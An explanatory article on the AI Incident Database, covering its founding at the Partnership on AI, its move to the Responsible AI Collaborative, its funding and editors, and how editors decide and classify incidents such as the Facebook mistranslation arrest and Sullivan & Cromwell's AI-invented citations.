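# The AI Incident Database: its origins at the Partnership on AI, its independence and its use

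## What is the AI Incident Database, and why did the Partnership on AI start it?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online archive of events in which artificial intelligence systems allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on it in late 2018. It opened in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI (PAI), an organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

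The AI Incident Database is an archive of numbered incidents, each with source documents attached. Incident 72, for example, happened in October 2017, when Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" into the Hebrew for "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The incident's page has a one-sentence summary, a date, the name of the company that built and operated the software, labels from four classification schemes, and 26 documents, most of them news articles from the same year. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the home page had reached 1828. One of the newest entries was about an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka and injured nobody.

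*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true. An incident report is a source document, such as a news article, that editors attach to an incident. The incident ID is the numbered record in which the editors summarise the event and collect its reports. A second news article about the same event therefore adds a report but does not increase the number of incidents.

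### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) began in 2016. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, its initial funding was multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Those companies also took seats on the board, alongside six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy. The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Every company that joins makes an annual contribution.

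PAI has rules meant to limit its corporate funders' influence. It treats the companies' main contributions as general operating support, which they cannot earmark for a particular programme, and directors do not decide the substance of individual projects. Companies still supplied 53% of revenue, and philanthropy the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The board chair that year was Jerremy Holland of Apple. PAI, the database's first host, therefore drew about half its money and half its board from companies, some of which built systems recorded in the database. Facebook made the translator in Incident 72, and Google's YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos to children in Incident 1.

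McGregor represented the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit PAI partner that runs prize competitions. He was a technical lead there for the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. He also worked at Syntiant, a company that makes chips for neural networks.

### From a missing list to a first collection

In 2018 PAI's members were discussing a taxonomy of AI failures, a consistent set of categories for sorting them, but they had no collection of failures to sort. The Next Web's *A closer look at the AI Incident Database of machine learning failures* (2021) and Vice's *This Database Is Finally Holding AI Accountable* both give this as the origin of the project. McGregor knew of the accident databases in aviation, and at a PAI meeting he committed to building the equivalent for AI. He described the job to Vice as supplying the "species" for the taxonomy. His later account in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*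 (McGregor, 2026) is broadly compatible, but puts more weight on companies repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. ABOUT ML, a PAI project on how developers should document machine learning systems, sponsored the work.

By 2020 several people kept their own lists of AI incidents. Catherine Olsson had started one while working in AI research, and Patrick Hall kept another from legal practice. Charlie Pownall collected cases as a specialist in reputation management, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville had gathered failures for his research. In the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) called such efforts admirable but hard to use. Someone looking for incidents relevant to a particular product had to page through links on Google Docs or GitHub, and each list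 was incomplete and reflected its keeper's view of what counted as an incident. All four contributed their material to the new database.

Sam Yoon, a research assistant contracted by PAI, then built most of the first collection. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the procedure. Yoon started with links that Yampolskiy and Olsson had assembled and used keywords from them in a series of Google searches. For each search, Yoon opened the promising results on the first three pages and kept those with good information about the event. Yoon also added other incidents found along the way, but excluded hypothetical cases, academic exercises and events without real harm.

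This was a sensible way to fill an empty archive quickly, but the early records reflect the interests of the keepers of the two lists and the ranking of a search engine. An event was unlikely to be included if neither list pointed to it or if the press had barely covered it.

Partnership on AI announced the database on 18 November 2020 in a post by McGregor, *When AI Systems Fail*. Early accounts of its size differ. In early December, McGregor told the newsletter The Batch, for *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, that it held 1,174 unique articles on 77 incidents. Another newsletter, Dynamically Typed, gave 93 incidents. The Next Web wrote in January 2021 of more than 1,000 incidents, but it appears to have confused incidents with reports, since Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail* gave "more than 1,000 reports" that same month. The figure of 77 is the safest of the three because it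 came from the person running the project, within weeks of the opening.

### The aviation and CVE models

McGregor took two existing systems as models. The first was the aviation database, which separates accidents from incidents. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them as they put it out. The AIID uses "incident" for both. In aviation, expert investigators examine the technical and human causes, and their findings go into the archive with the flight data. Anyone can search the cases by criteria such as aircraft, weather and phase of flight.

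The case for copying this rests on aviation's safety record. McGregor wrote that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, a number he took from a blog post, and he credited "continual self-examination" with part of the improvement. Safety systems and training also improved over those decades, partly as a result of investigations, so the 81-fold figure doesn't show how much keeping a database contributed.

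The second model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared numbering system for publicly known computer security flaws, which held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Researchers and software makers use the CVE numbers to be sure that they are all discussing the same flaw, and a separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates how severe the flaws are. CVE also covers software in every industry, so it suited AI better than a system designed for aircraft.

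The comparison with aviation fails because the AIID collects its information differently. United States law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. No such requirement existed for AI in 2020, and later laws, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. The AIID also had no investigators who could recover a system's logs and work out why it failed. It relied on published work by journalists and academics, so according to its own account of its methods, readers should treat the collection as representative of "public incidents" only.

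Defining AI is a further difficulty. An aircraft is easy to recognise and operates in a well-understood setting, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* notes that computer scientists and philosophers have never settled what counts as artificial intelligence. The early collection was broad enough to include the flight control system involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although that system followed fixed rules and had learned nothing from data.

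The database's reliance on the press affects what anyone can count. McGregor treated the number of reports on an incident as a rough measure of public interest, and acknowledged that heavily reported events tend to be "more damaging, more sensational, or both". The number is noisy even as a measure of interest. The 26 documents under Incident 72 include a Hacker News discussion thread and one about a Kansas drug case in which a highway trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search the car.

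Counting incidents instead of reports removes some of this noise, but it doesn't show why the count changes over time. One hope in the founding paper was that researchers could track AI failures across a whole population of cases, such as changes in the rate of policing incidents. A search for "policing" returned 14 incidents. If that number later doubled, the cause could be more failures, more police forces using AI or more reporters covering them, and researchers could not tell which from the archive alone. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, has since acknowledged to TIME that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in recorded incidents.

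### A risk officer looks up "translate"

Even so, most of the uses McGregor had in mind needed only one relevant record. Among the four kinds of user he described, a product manager planning recommendations for children would find the YouTube Kids incident and write requirements to avoid a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find Incident 36, in which a Chinese system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus, and would add images of people to the safety tests. Researchers would cite incidents by number.

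The fourth user is a risk officer, whose job is to limit a company's legal, financial and reputational exposure. The officer works for a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the database for "translate" and finds 40 reports, including coverage of the "good morning" arrest. From these, the officer learns that no available technology can rule out such an error, but that the company can reduce the damage, for example by telling readers clearly that a machine translated the text.

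Judging by the attached reports, a label might not have been enough. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), the man had posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the West Bank building site where he worked. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture made the supposed threat more believable. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police questioned him, realised the mistake and released him after a few hours. If the officers already knew that they were reading a machine translation, which seems likely, a label would have changed little. The risk officer would do better to ask who might act on a translation without checking it, though a social network has less control over that than over its own labels. A one-line summary of the incident would not have prompted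 that question, which is a decent argument for keeping the full text of the reports.

McGregor also wanted the database to help people argue for safeguards. Every incident has its own web address, so an employee who wants a safeguard can send colleagues a link to the case that justifies it. Once somebody has listed and shared the bad outcomes, he wrote, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". A company can still proceed, but it can no longer claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

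### How disagreement shaped the design

PAI could host such an archive only if its members accepted its contents, and they disagreed about many things. McGregor's founding paper illustrates this with an episode from 2018. That September, Google launched a contest, which *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018) presented as a response to geographical bias in computer vision. A standard image classifier failed to apply wedding labels properly to wedding photographs from some parts of the world. Competitors trained models on Open Images, a dataset drawn mostly from North America and Europe, and the organisers tested them on photographs that volunteers had contributed from other regions.

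A PAI working group on fairness considered endorsing the contest but could not, because its members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor does not set out the two sides, but they are easy to infer. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes about people neglected in the training data treats them more fairly, but it may also make them easier to watch. Someone worried mainly about surveillance could therefore accept every claim Google made about bias and still refuse to endorse the contest.

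PAI had been unable to agree on whether to praise a contest, so it was unlikely to agree on who was to blame for a death. McGregor therefore designed the database to need as few joint judgements as possible. Incidents had numbers instead of titles, partly because descriptions change as facts emerge and partly because companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on the wording. The database grouped conflicting accounts of an incident under one number. Incident 3, the Boeing crashes, had 18 reports at the start, and readers could see that people disagreed about how far the technology and human factors were each at fault.

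Classification worked in a similar way. Each group could create its own taxonomy within a namespace, a prefix that shows whose label it is. In McGregor's mock-up, a fairness organisation might tag an incident "Fairness:RacialBias" while a consultancy tagged the same one "Industry:Policing". Neither needed the other's consent, and a user could filter by both. As in the CVE model, the database gave each incident a common number and left the interpretation to others. The members had originally wanted a consistent way to classify failures, but the system they got could hold many.

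McGregor seems to have become less hopeful about agreement as he revised the paper. The 2020 version describes both sides of such debates gradually finding common ground through exposure to each other. The conference version, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), drops the Google episode, describes members' views as often diametrically opposed, and says that "convergence of views is not expected". PAI made a similar argument to the US government that August. Its *Response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology Request for Information* (2021) explained that stakeholders seldom agree even on the cause of an incident or the scale of its effects, and gave this as the reason for not imposing a single classification.

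The design still required judgement. Editors decided whether a new article described a new incident or belonged under an existing number, and somebody had to decide that Boeing's flight control software was AI. The rule against titles did not last. Incident 72 is now titled "Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest", and Atherton and McGregor ask editors to give every incident a title, with words such as "allegedly" where the evidence calls for them.

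## How did the database become independent, and who runs and funds it now?

In July 2021, McGregor still referred to the archive as the Partnership on AI's in a post on the AI Incident Database's *Blog*. On 29 March 2022, the Responsible AI Collaborative announced that the database had formed a new organisation "with a 5x expansion of funding", but did not give the budget before or after the increase. The announcement came in a job advertisement, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff*, which offered market wages for remote work on open-source software.

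The Collaborative's exact date of incorporation is unclear. It was hiring in March 2022 and later filed a tax return for that year, so Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, must be wrong to give 2023 as the year it formed. The mistake probably comes from the year of the tax authority's ruling on the nonprofit, which Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, another summary, gives as 2023.

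Neither the advertisement nor McGregor's 2026 history includes a reason for the database leaving PAI. He wrote only that he built it first with PAI's help and later through an organisation "we founded to steward the work". PAI seems to have published nothing about the handover. Disagreements among PAI's members had shaped the database's design, but that is not evidence that they caused the separation.

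McGregor explained that "Collaborative" in the new name signalled that many parties, including companies and governments, would collect and share incidents. He conceded in the same post that this network had not formed as he had hoped.

The new organisation reached full staffing on 12 July 2022, when it held its first all-staff meeting by video. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists eight full-time and part-time staff, who joined from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Four of them built the website. Khoa Lam was the database editor, Janet Schwartz handled operations, and McGregor worked on both editing and product. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a longtime volunteer, became executive director.

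By December of the first year, the engineers had made it possible to submit incidents in 133 languages and read the whole site in English, French or Spanish, McGregor (2022) told subscribers in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*. Readers could also sign up for alerts about a particular incident or company, and companies involved in an incident could post a response to it.

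### The two boards

An older list on Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page has 13 directors, seven of whom worked for Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The other six came from universities, civil society groups, a foundation and PAI's own staff. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair when PAI announced in *Updated Bylaws Expand Size and Grow Diversity of Voices on Board* that it planned to grow the board to 18. PAI's rules kept directors out of the substance of individual projects, so the companies' seats formally gave them no say over incident records.

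The Collaborative has a much smaller board, and its members have all worked on AI incidents. Anyone who wants to help govern the project must tell the Collaborative what they intend to contribute. An early version of the database's *About* page listed McGregor, Patrick Hall and Helen Toner as the three voting members. Hall had submitted more incident reports than anyone else. Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and oversaw CSET's taxonomy for the database.

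The early leadership still had ties to AI developers. Toner was also a director of OpenAI, and Dadkhahnikoo ran the Collaborative alongside his job as a product manager at Google Cloud. These ties were personal and gave neither company a seat on the board. Dadkhahnikoo sat on the board without a vote, as did Kit Harris of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

McGregor and Toner, the two former voting members with the closest links to that first period, are now emeritus members with no governance position. The July 2026 version of the AI Incident Database's *About* page lists Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond as the voting members. Hall teaches at George Washington University's business school. Frase heads Veraitech and advises Virginia Tech on testing AI systems. Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University, where he founded a centre for research on the safety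 of machine intelligence.

McGregor is now executive director, a post that Dadkhahnikoo and Scott Cambo held before him. The founder manages the organisation but has no vote on the board that oversees him. None of the three voting members is listed as working for a large AI developer, which is a change from PAI. But oversight now rests with three people, all of them contributors, and nobody on the board represents the companies or the people whom the incidents concern.

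Some biographies on that page are years out of date. It still lists Toner as an OpenAI director, although she left that board in November 2023. It also lists McGregor as a director at the Digital Safety Research Institute, a research body that supports the database. In June 2026 he instead described himself as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the founding lead research engineer at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the Collaborative's executive director. MIT's *Sean McGregor* profile also lists him as the leader of a project on benchmarks for AI agents.

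### Grants and tax filings

The largest grant on public record is $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation, whose president is the writer Sam Harris. GrantExec's *Waking Up Foundation* page lists it under 2023, but Granted AI dates it to 2022. The correct year is almost certainly 2022, because GrantExec's figure for the foundation's assets in the year of the grant, $655,179, matches the end-of-2022 balance implied by later accounts on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax returns. Granted AI also lists the grant twice, apparently by mistake, since the other summaries list it once.

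The grant was nearly a third of the $1.785 million that the foundation gave away that year. It may account for much of the "5x expansion" announced in March 2022, though the Collaborative did not name the source of that money. The foundation made no grant to the Collaborative in 2024. Its five grants that year included $300,000 to another organisation for work on extreme AI risks.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a further $100,000 for maintaining the database, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant page is undated. The Mozilla Foundation chose the Collaborative for the 2023 cohort of its technology fund, which supported tools for auditing AI systems, but its profile of the project doesn't list an amount. McGregor planned to use past incidents to build risk checklists for auditors. The website's menu included "Risk Checklists" in 2024, but the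 item was gone by 2026.

The two known amounts add up to $650,000. The Collaborative's tax returns do not show the rest of its funding. For 2023 it reported no revenue, expenses or employees, and no pay for McGregor or Dadkhahnikoo, because the expenses are reported by its fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and spends money on behalf of another project. The arrangement is common and legal, but it means that the Collaborative's filings do not show how much it spends on editors, engineers or servers.

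### The Digital Safety Research Institute

On 20 February 2024 the Collaborative's board announced that the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit safety research organisation UL Research Institutes, would continue developing the database's code. According to the Responsible AI Collaborative's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), the Collaborative remained steward of the data, while DSRI took on the software and would use the database in its own research on AI assessment and consumer safety. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* gives the same terms but no figure for the arrangement's value.

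DSRI's director, Jill Crisman, saw the database as a first step in reducing harm from AI, because engineers could study past incidents and design ways to detect or prevent similar ones. In *Learning from the Past*, Crisman (2024) also invited volunteers to help index reports, so the database still needed outside labour despite the institute's support.

The arrangement kept the engineering team together. César Varela, Luna McNulty, Pablo Costa and Clara Youdale Pinelli built the site for the Collaborative in 2022, and the About page now lists all four under DSRI. The two organisations also share senior people. McGregor helped start DSRI, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, lists him under UL Research Institutes and his co-authors Atherton and Frase under the Collaborative. Underwriters Laboratories, the safety organisation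 that UL Research Institutes is named after, funds Hammond's centre at Northwestern.

The Collaborative is independent of PAI but depends heavily on one outside institution, DSRI, for its software. If DSRI stopped supporting it, the Collaborative would still have the data and the open-source code but would again need to find money for engineers.

### What the corporate sponsors get

Hosting costs rose sharply in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November alone, the site had sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the entire database. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wondered whether some of the visitors were AI agents. He counted more than 400,000 active users for 2025 and said that none came through advertising.

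McGregor proposed to pay for the work by recruiting sponsors from the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing legal and operational risks. He thought foundation grants were poorly suited to maintenance. A one-year trial would be open to a limited number of independent AI safety and compliance organisations. Trustible, which sells software for overseeing a company's use of AI, would lead the first group. McGregor did not publish a price.

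Sponsors receive early and guaranteed access to incident data, opportunities for joint branding, and "direct input into the development of the database". Direct input could mean asking for a better search tool or influencing what the editors collect. The second reading is harder to dismiss because the first item on McGregor's list of what contributions pay for is adding and labelling new incidents.

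In its announcement, *Trustible Leads Inaugural Sponsor Cohort for the AI Incident Database*, Trustible promised not to influence which incidents the database records or how the editors evaluate them. Its co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong praised the Collaborative for having "kept editorial control in-house". In return for its support, Trustible can show incident reports in its product and alert customers when a new incident involves a model or supplier they use. The two organisations will also publish joint research.

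This is a clear commitment, but it comes from one sponsor and covers only its own conduct. McGregor's invitation doesn't set the same condition for other sponsors, whereas PAI's ban on earmarking covered all its main corporate funders. The Collaborative could settle the matter by publishing a short rule limiting all sponsors' "direct input" to software and data formats.

The commercial pressure also differs from the pressure at PAI. A company that builds AI systems would usually prefer fewer incidents with its name on them. A compliance company sells protection against incidents, so it gains when customers see many of them and take them seriously. McGregor himself told potential sponsors that people need solutions once they have seen the problem through incidents. The editors therefore have a reason to be careful about which incidents they admit, though there is no sign that Trustible has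 pressed them to admit more.

### One editor and half the incidents

Money for servers would do little about the project's other dependence, which is on Daniel Atherton. The AI Incident Database publishes a table of the people who have submitted the most material. These were its top three entries in July 2026:

| Contributor | New incidents | Reports added to existing incidents | Total report contributions |
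|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 1,011 | 3,336 |
| Anonymous | 156 | 244 | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 230 | 417 |

Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents, almost ten times as many as Lam, the next named person. That was probably a little over half of the archive at the time, since the incident numbers had reached only 1828 four months later, in mid-November. The contributions credited to "Anonymous" may come from any number of people.

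The editing team used to be larger. Atherton, Lam, Kate Perkins and Schwartz signed *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) in May 2023, but the About page now lists Lam and Perkins as former data editors. Atherton and McGregor are the only current incident editors, so the person who submits most of the new incidents is also one of the two people who decide what to do with submissions. Both editors have other jobs. Atherton, who has a doctorate in English, teaches at Georgetown.

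Having one person do most of the work helps keep the database consistent. Atherton has read thousands of reports and can remember how he handled a similar case, which is difficult for a changing group of volunteers. He is also likely to word summaries in much the same way from month to month. But if he reads little about a country or an industry, the archive will have the same gap, because few other people submit enough reports to fill it.

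Trends are harder to interpret for the same reason. Lam was the main database editor in 2022, and Atherton has since become by far the largest contributor. A rise in recorded incidents between those periods could partly come from the change of editor, or from one editor working longer hours. Comparing years would require knowing how many hours the editors spent searching in each, which the Collaborative does not appear to publish.

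The database's two part-time editors may be short of time. Atherton has written every issue of the regular incident roundup since the one for March 2024. It came out monthly at first, then every two months, and since late 2025 it has covered three months at a time. The About page also lists people whose large collections of incidents are "pending ingestion", meaning not yet added to the database. Researchers from CSET and the University of California, Irvine were on that list in the early version of the page and were still there in July 2026, so either their collections have waited for years or nobody has updated the list.

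If Atherton left, the existing records would survive, since anyone can download the complete database. The editorial guide that he and McGregor revised in October 2026 would help a successor apply the same rules, but the Collaborative would probably add few new incidents until it found that successor. McGregor has listed automated pipelines among the projects that new funding could support. These might find candidate incidents faster, but somebody would still have to read the reports and decide whether they belonged in the database.

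## How do editors decide what counts as an AI incident, and how do they classify it?

The current rules are in the second version of the editorial guide, which Atherton and McGregor dated 1 October 2026. An editor who wants to create an incident should be able to answer yes to five questions:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
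3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did a person, organisation, property or institution suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Causation is often the hardest of these to establish. Editors use a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company collects data about its staff to train a model, then leaks the data because it set ordinary file permissions badly, the leak is not an AI incident, because it would have happened whatever the company planned to do with the data. A deepfake scam passes the test, even if the software worked as its maker intended, because the scammer relied on the fake to deceive the victim.

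An AI system can pass this test without being the only or main cause. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that "implicated" does not mean that a developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. The but-for question concerns what would have happened without the system, so Paeth and colleagues accept that editors may be unable to answer it with certainty.

The threshold for harm is fairly low. An unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify. But a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users does not qualify unless it has a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

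An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors can record one when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked. This rule keeps out a lot of routine safety stops, but it also leaves out events that an engineer would want to know about. If two robots made the same dangerous movement, the database would probably include only the one that a person stopped.

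A deepfake detector's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI made a video. If reporting after an incident is published undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise the record or remove it from the incident collection.

### A bankruptcy motion with invented citations

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. According to Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, AI tools had invented case citations and misquoted real authorities in the motion. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner spotted the errors. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, sent the judge an apology and a list of dozens of corrections. He wrote that the firm required its lawyers to check everything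 AI produced, but that they had not followed the rules.

Atherton and McGregor use the motion as an example in their guide, and it easily passes all five questions. One firm filed one document in one court on a known date. Dietderich admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as true. Without AI, the motion would probably not have cited cases that do not exist. The court and the opposing lawyers had to deal with the errors, which counts as harm even though the firm corrected them. The evidence is the firm's own letter.

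If a colleague had noticed the invented cases before the firm filed anything, editors would normally treat the draft as a product error or an issue, because nobody had used it for anything that mattered. The reason for not calling it a near harm is less clear, since the colleague prevented a bad filing much as the worker prevented an injury by cutting the robot's power.

The answer seems to be that Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough that it can include human operators and an organisation's workflow. The database lists the firm's "AI-assisted legal drafting workflow" as one of the implicated systems. On that reading, a lawyer who checks citations is one of the workflow's own safeguards. The guide does not state this explicitly, and an editor could reasonably argue the opposite.

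The incident's date is 9 April, when the firm filed the motion, although the apology came nine days later and Reuters reported it on 21 April. Editors use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report only if they cannot establish when the harm happened, and the publication date of the main source only as a last resort.

The AI Incident Database titled *Incident 1558* "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The title follows the rules in the guide by using the past tense, naming the deployer and stating what went wrong. However, "Reportedly" is more cautious than necessary, because editors may state an event directly once the company has admitted it, and the guide's example title omits the word.

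The firm's tool is undisclosed, so the developer field contains only a general class, "Generative AI developers". Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from a law firm's clients or from the popularity of their products. A wrong guess would link the incident to an uninvolved company, and anyone counting incidents by developer would repeat the mistake.

Wilbur reported no sanction against the firm. If the judge imposed one later, an editor would add it to Incident 1558, because it would be a consequence of the same filing. Without this rule, editors could record separate incidents for the filing, the apology and the fine that all came from one bad motion.

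Editors still match new reports to incidents by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports to test software that could help by ranking existing incidents by how closely their text resembled a report. Giving the software each report's body as well as its title improved its ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the results do not show whether the software could recognise a new one.

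### Issues and variants

A report can contain a useful warning without meeting the definition of an incident. By late 2022, a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category for them, the AI issue, which covers alleged harms that have not happened yet or that nobody has detected. One of their examples was the finding that small changes to street signs could fool machine learning systems, a weakness that nobody had exploited.

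Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints was a harder case. The database had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using it on Palestinians, but none identified a Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The editors therefore held the reports back. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a harm, because it affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But soldiers at a checkpoint might impose much the same harms without the software, in which case the but-for test fails.

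Classifying the reports as issues would keep them in the database without settling that argument, though it would slightly favour one side. A system that never misidentified anyone could remain an issue for years, no matter how many people it monitored, and critics of surveillance might consider that the worse outcome.

If somebody reported every misidentification at the checkpoints, writing a full record for each would soon overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed grouping such events as variants of the first incident, provided that the system was the same and the causes and harms were similar. The database accepts variants that nobody has reported elsewhere, so they need less outside evidence than a new incident. McGregor and colleagues also hoped to collect enough examples of harmful inputs and outputs to use in safety tests, starting with bad text from generative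 models.

The 2022 paper included a new identifier for citing a particular variant, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace shows who issued the number. For example, AIID:72.1 would be the first variant of the Facebook translation incident, and a national database could use a country code in place of "AIID".

The longer identifier does not seem to have come into general use. The database's pages still use plain numbers such as 1558, as did Paeth and McGregor when they cited incidents in their later study of editing. They had designed the longer format for the network of linked databases that McGregor had hoped for.

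The variant label also applies to fewer cases than the 2022 proposal might suggest. Wilbur describes several filings with errors like Sullivan & Cromwell's, including one that cost two New York lawyers a $5,000 fine in 2023. An editor could not safely call that filing a variant of Incident 1558 without knowing that both firms had used the same tool. Atherton and McGregor recommend giving each such event its own number and linking them as related incidents. Repeated errors by unnamed tools can therefore add more to the incident count than repeated errors by a single known system.

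### The Dutch benefits scandal and other hard cases

According to Atherton and colleagues, Khoa Lam, then the senior editor, told readers in 2023 that the most important challenge was deciding whether something was an incident. Paeth and colleagues later reviewed the archive to find the kinds of cases that caused the most trouble.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was hard to record as an incident. The tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of fraud, in part because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The accusations caused severe financial hardship, and many children went into foster care. The government resigned in January 2021. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the incident began, because it was unclear when the authority had introduced the faulty algorithm. They also could not say when it ended, because the damage to families was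 deep and lasting. And they had to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family.

The editors used a single record, Incident 101, which the AI Incident Database dates to 1 September 2018. But one of the attached articles describes false accusations from 2013, and another begins with a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012. Under the current rules, an ongoing episode takes the date of its first documented harm, so 2018 looks too late unless the algorithm was not used before that year. Two of the six attached articles are mainly about a different system, which the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation.

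Incident 101 also lists the developer as "Unknown", a label that editors should now avoid. Atherton and McGregor prefer planned clean-ups of old records to occasional corrections, which makes changes easier to track. In the meantime, researchers who sort the archive by date will find older records that do not follow the current rules.

Harm can also be spread across so many people that it is hard to identify in any one of them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* is based on New York University research into YouTube's recommendations after the 2020 US presidential election. The people who most doubted the result received three times as many recommendations for videos about election fraud as those who doubted it least. A few extra recommendations hardly injure any one viewer. Paeth and colleagues thought the danger was to society, if one accepts that polarising political discussion is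 itself a harm. The editors still listed the harmed party as "YouTube users skeptical of US election results".

Incident 348 probably would not qualify today. Atherton and McGregor now classify a study as an issue if it finds a pattern but does not identify particular events. YouTube did make these recommendations to the people in the study, but if that were enough to qualify, almost any study of a live recommendation system would be an incident, which is probably not the purpose of the rule.

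Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to divide into incidents. Editors may record a whole campaign as one incident and create another for an event within it that has its own victim, date or consequences. For instance, a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own incident number, while other records cover wider Russian campaigns. Separate records make individual events easier to find, but the total can then include both a campaign and an event within it.

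In other cases the facts are missing. Reports on a series of Tesla crashes may lack the technical detail an editor needs to distinguish their causes. Sometimes only the company has the information, and sometimes nobody does because the system kept poor logs or somebody destroyed them. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help only where the information still existed.

### The CSET and GMF taxonomies

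Two taxonomies add detail to the basic records. CSET's taxonomy describes harms, while the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes the technical causes. Annotators have applied both to the Dutch scandal.

CSET recognises an AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or issue directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also separates harms that have occurred from those that may occur. CSET calls a harm tangible if people can observe and verify it, such as an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harms have no material effect or cannot be observed directly.

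The Dutch families lost money, which is a tangible harm, and the algorithm discriminated against people with a second nationality, which is an intangible harm. CSET's note on the incident mentions "financial harm and intangible harm". The labels in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* list public administration as the sector and nation of origin, citizenship and immigrant status as the basis on which the harm was distributed.

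GMF has separate labels for what a system was meant to do, which technology it used and why it failed. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They can also attach a passage from the reports and explain their choice. Even a "known" cause is therefore an expert's judgement, which the company may never have confirmed.

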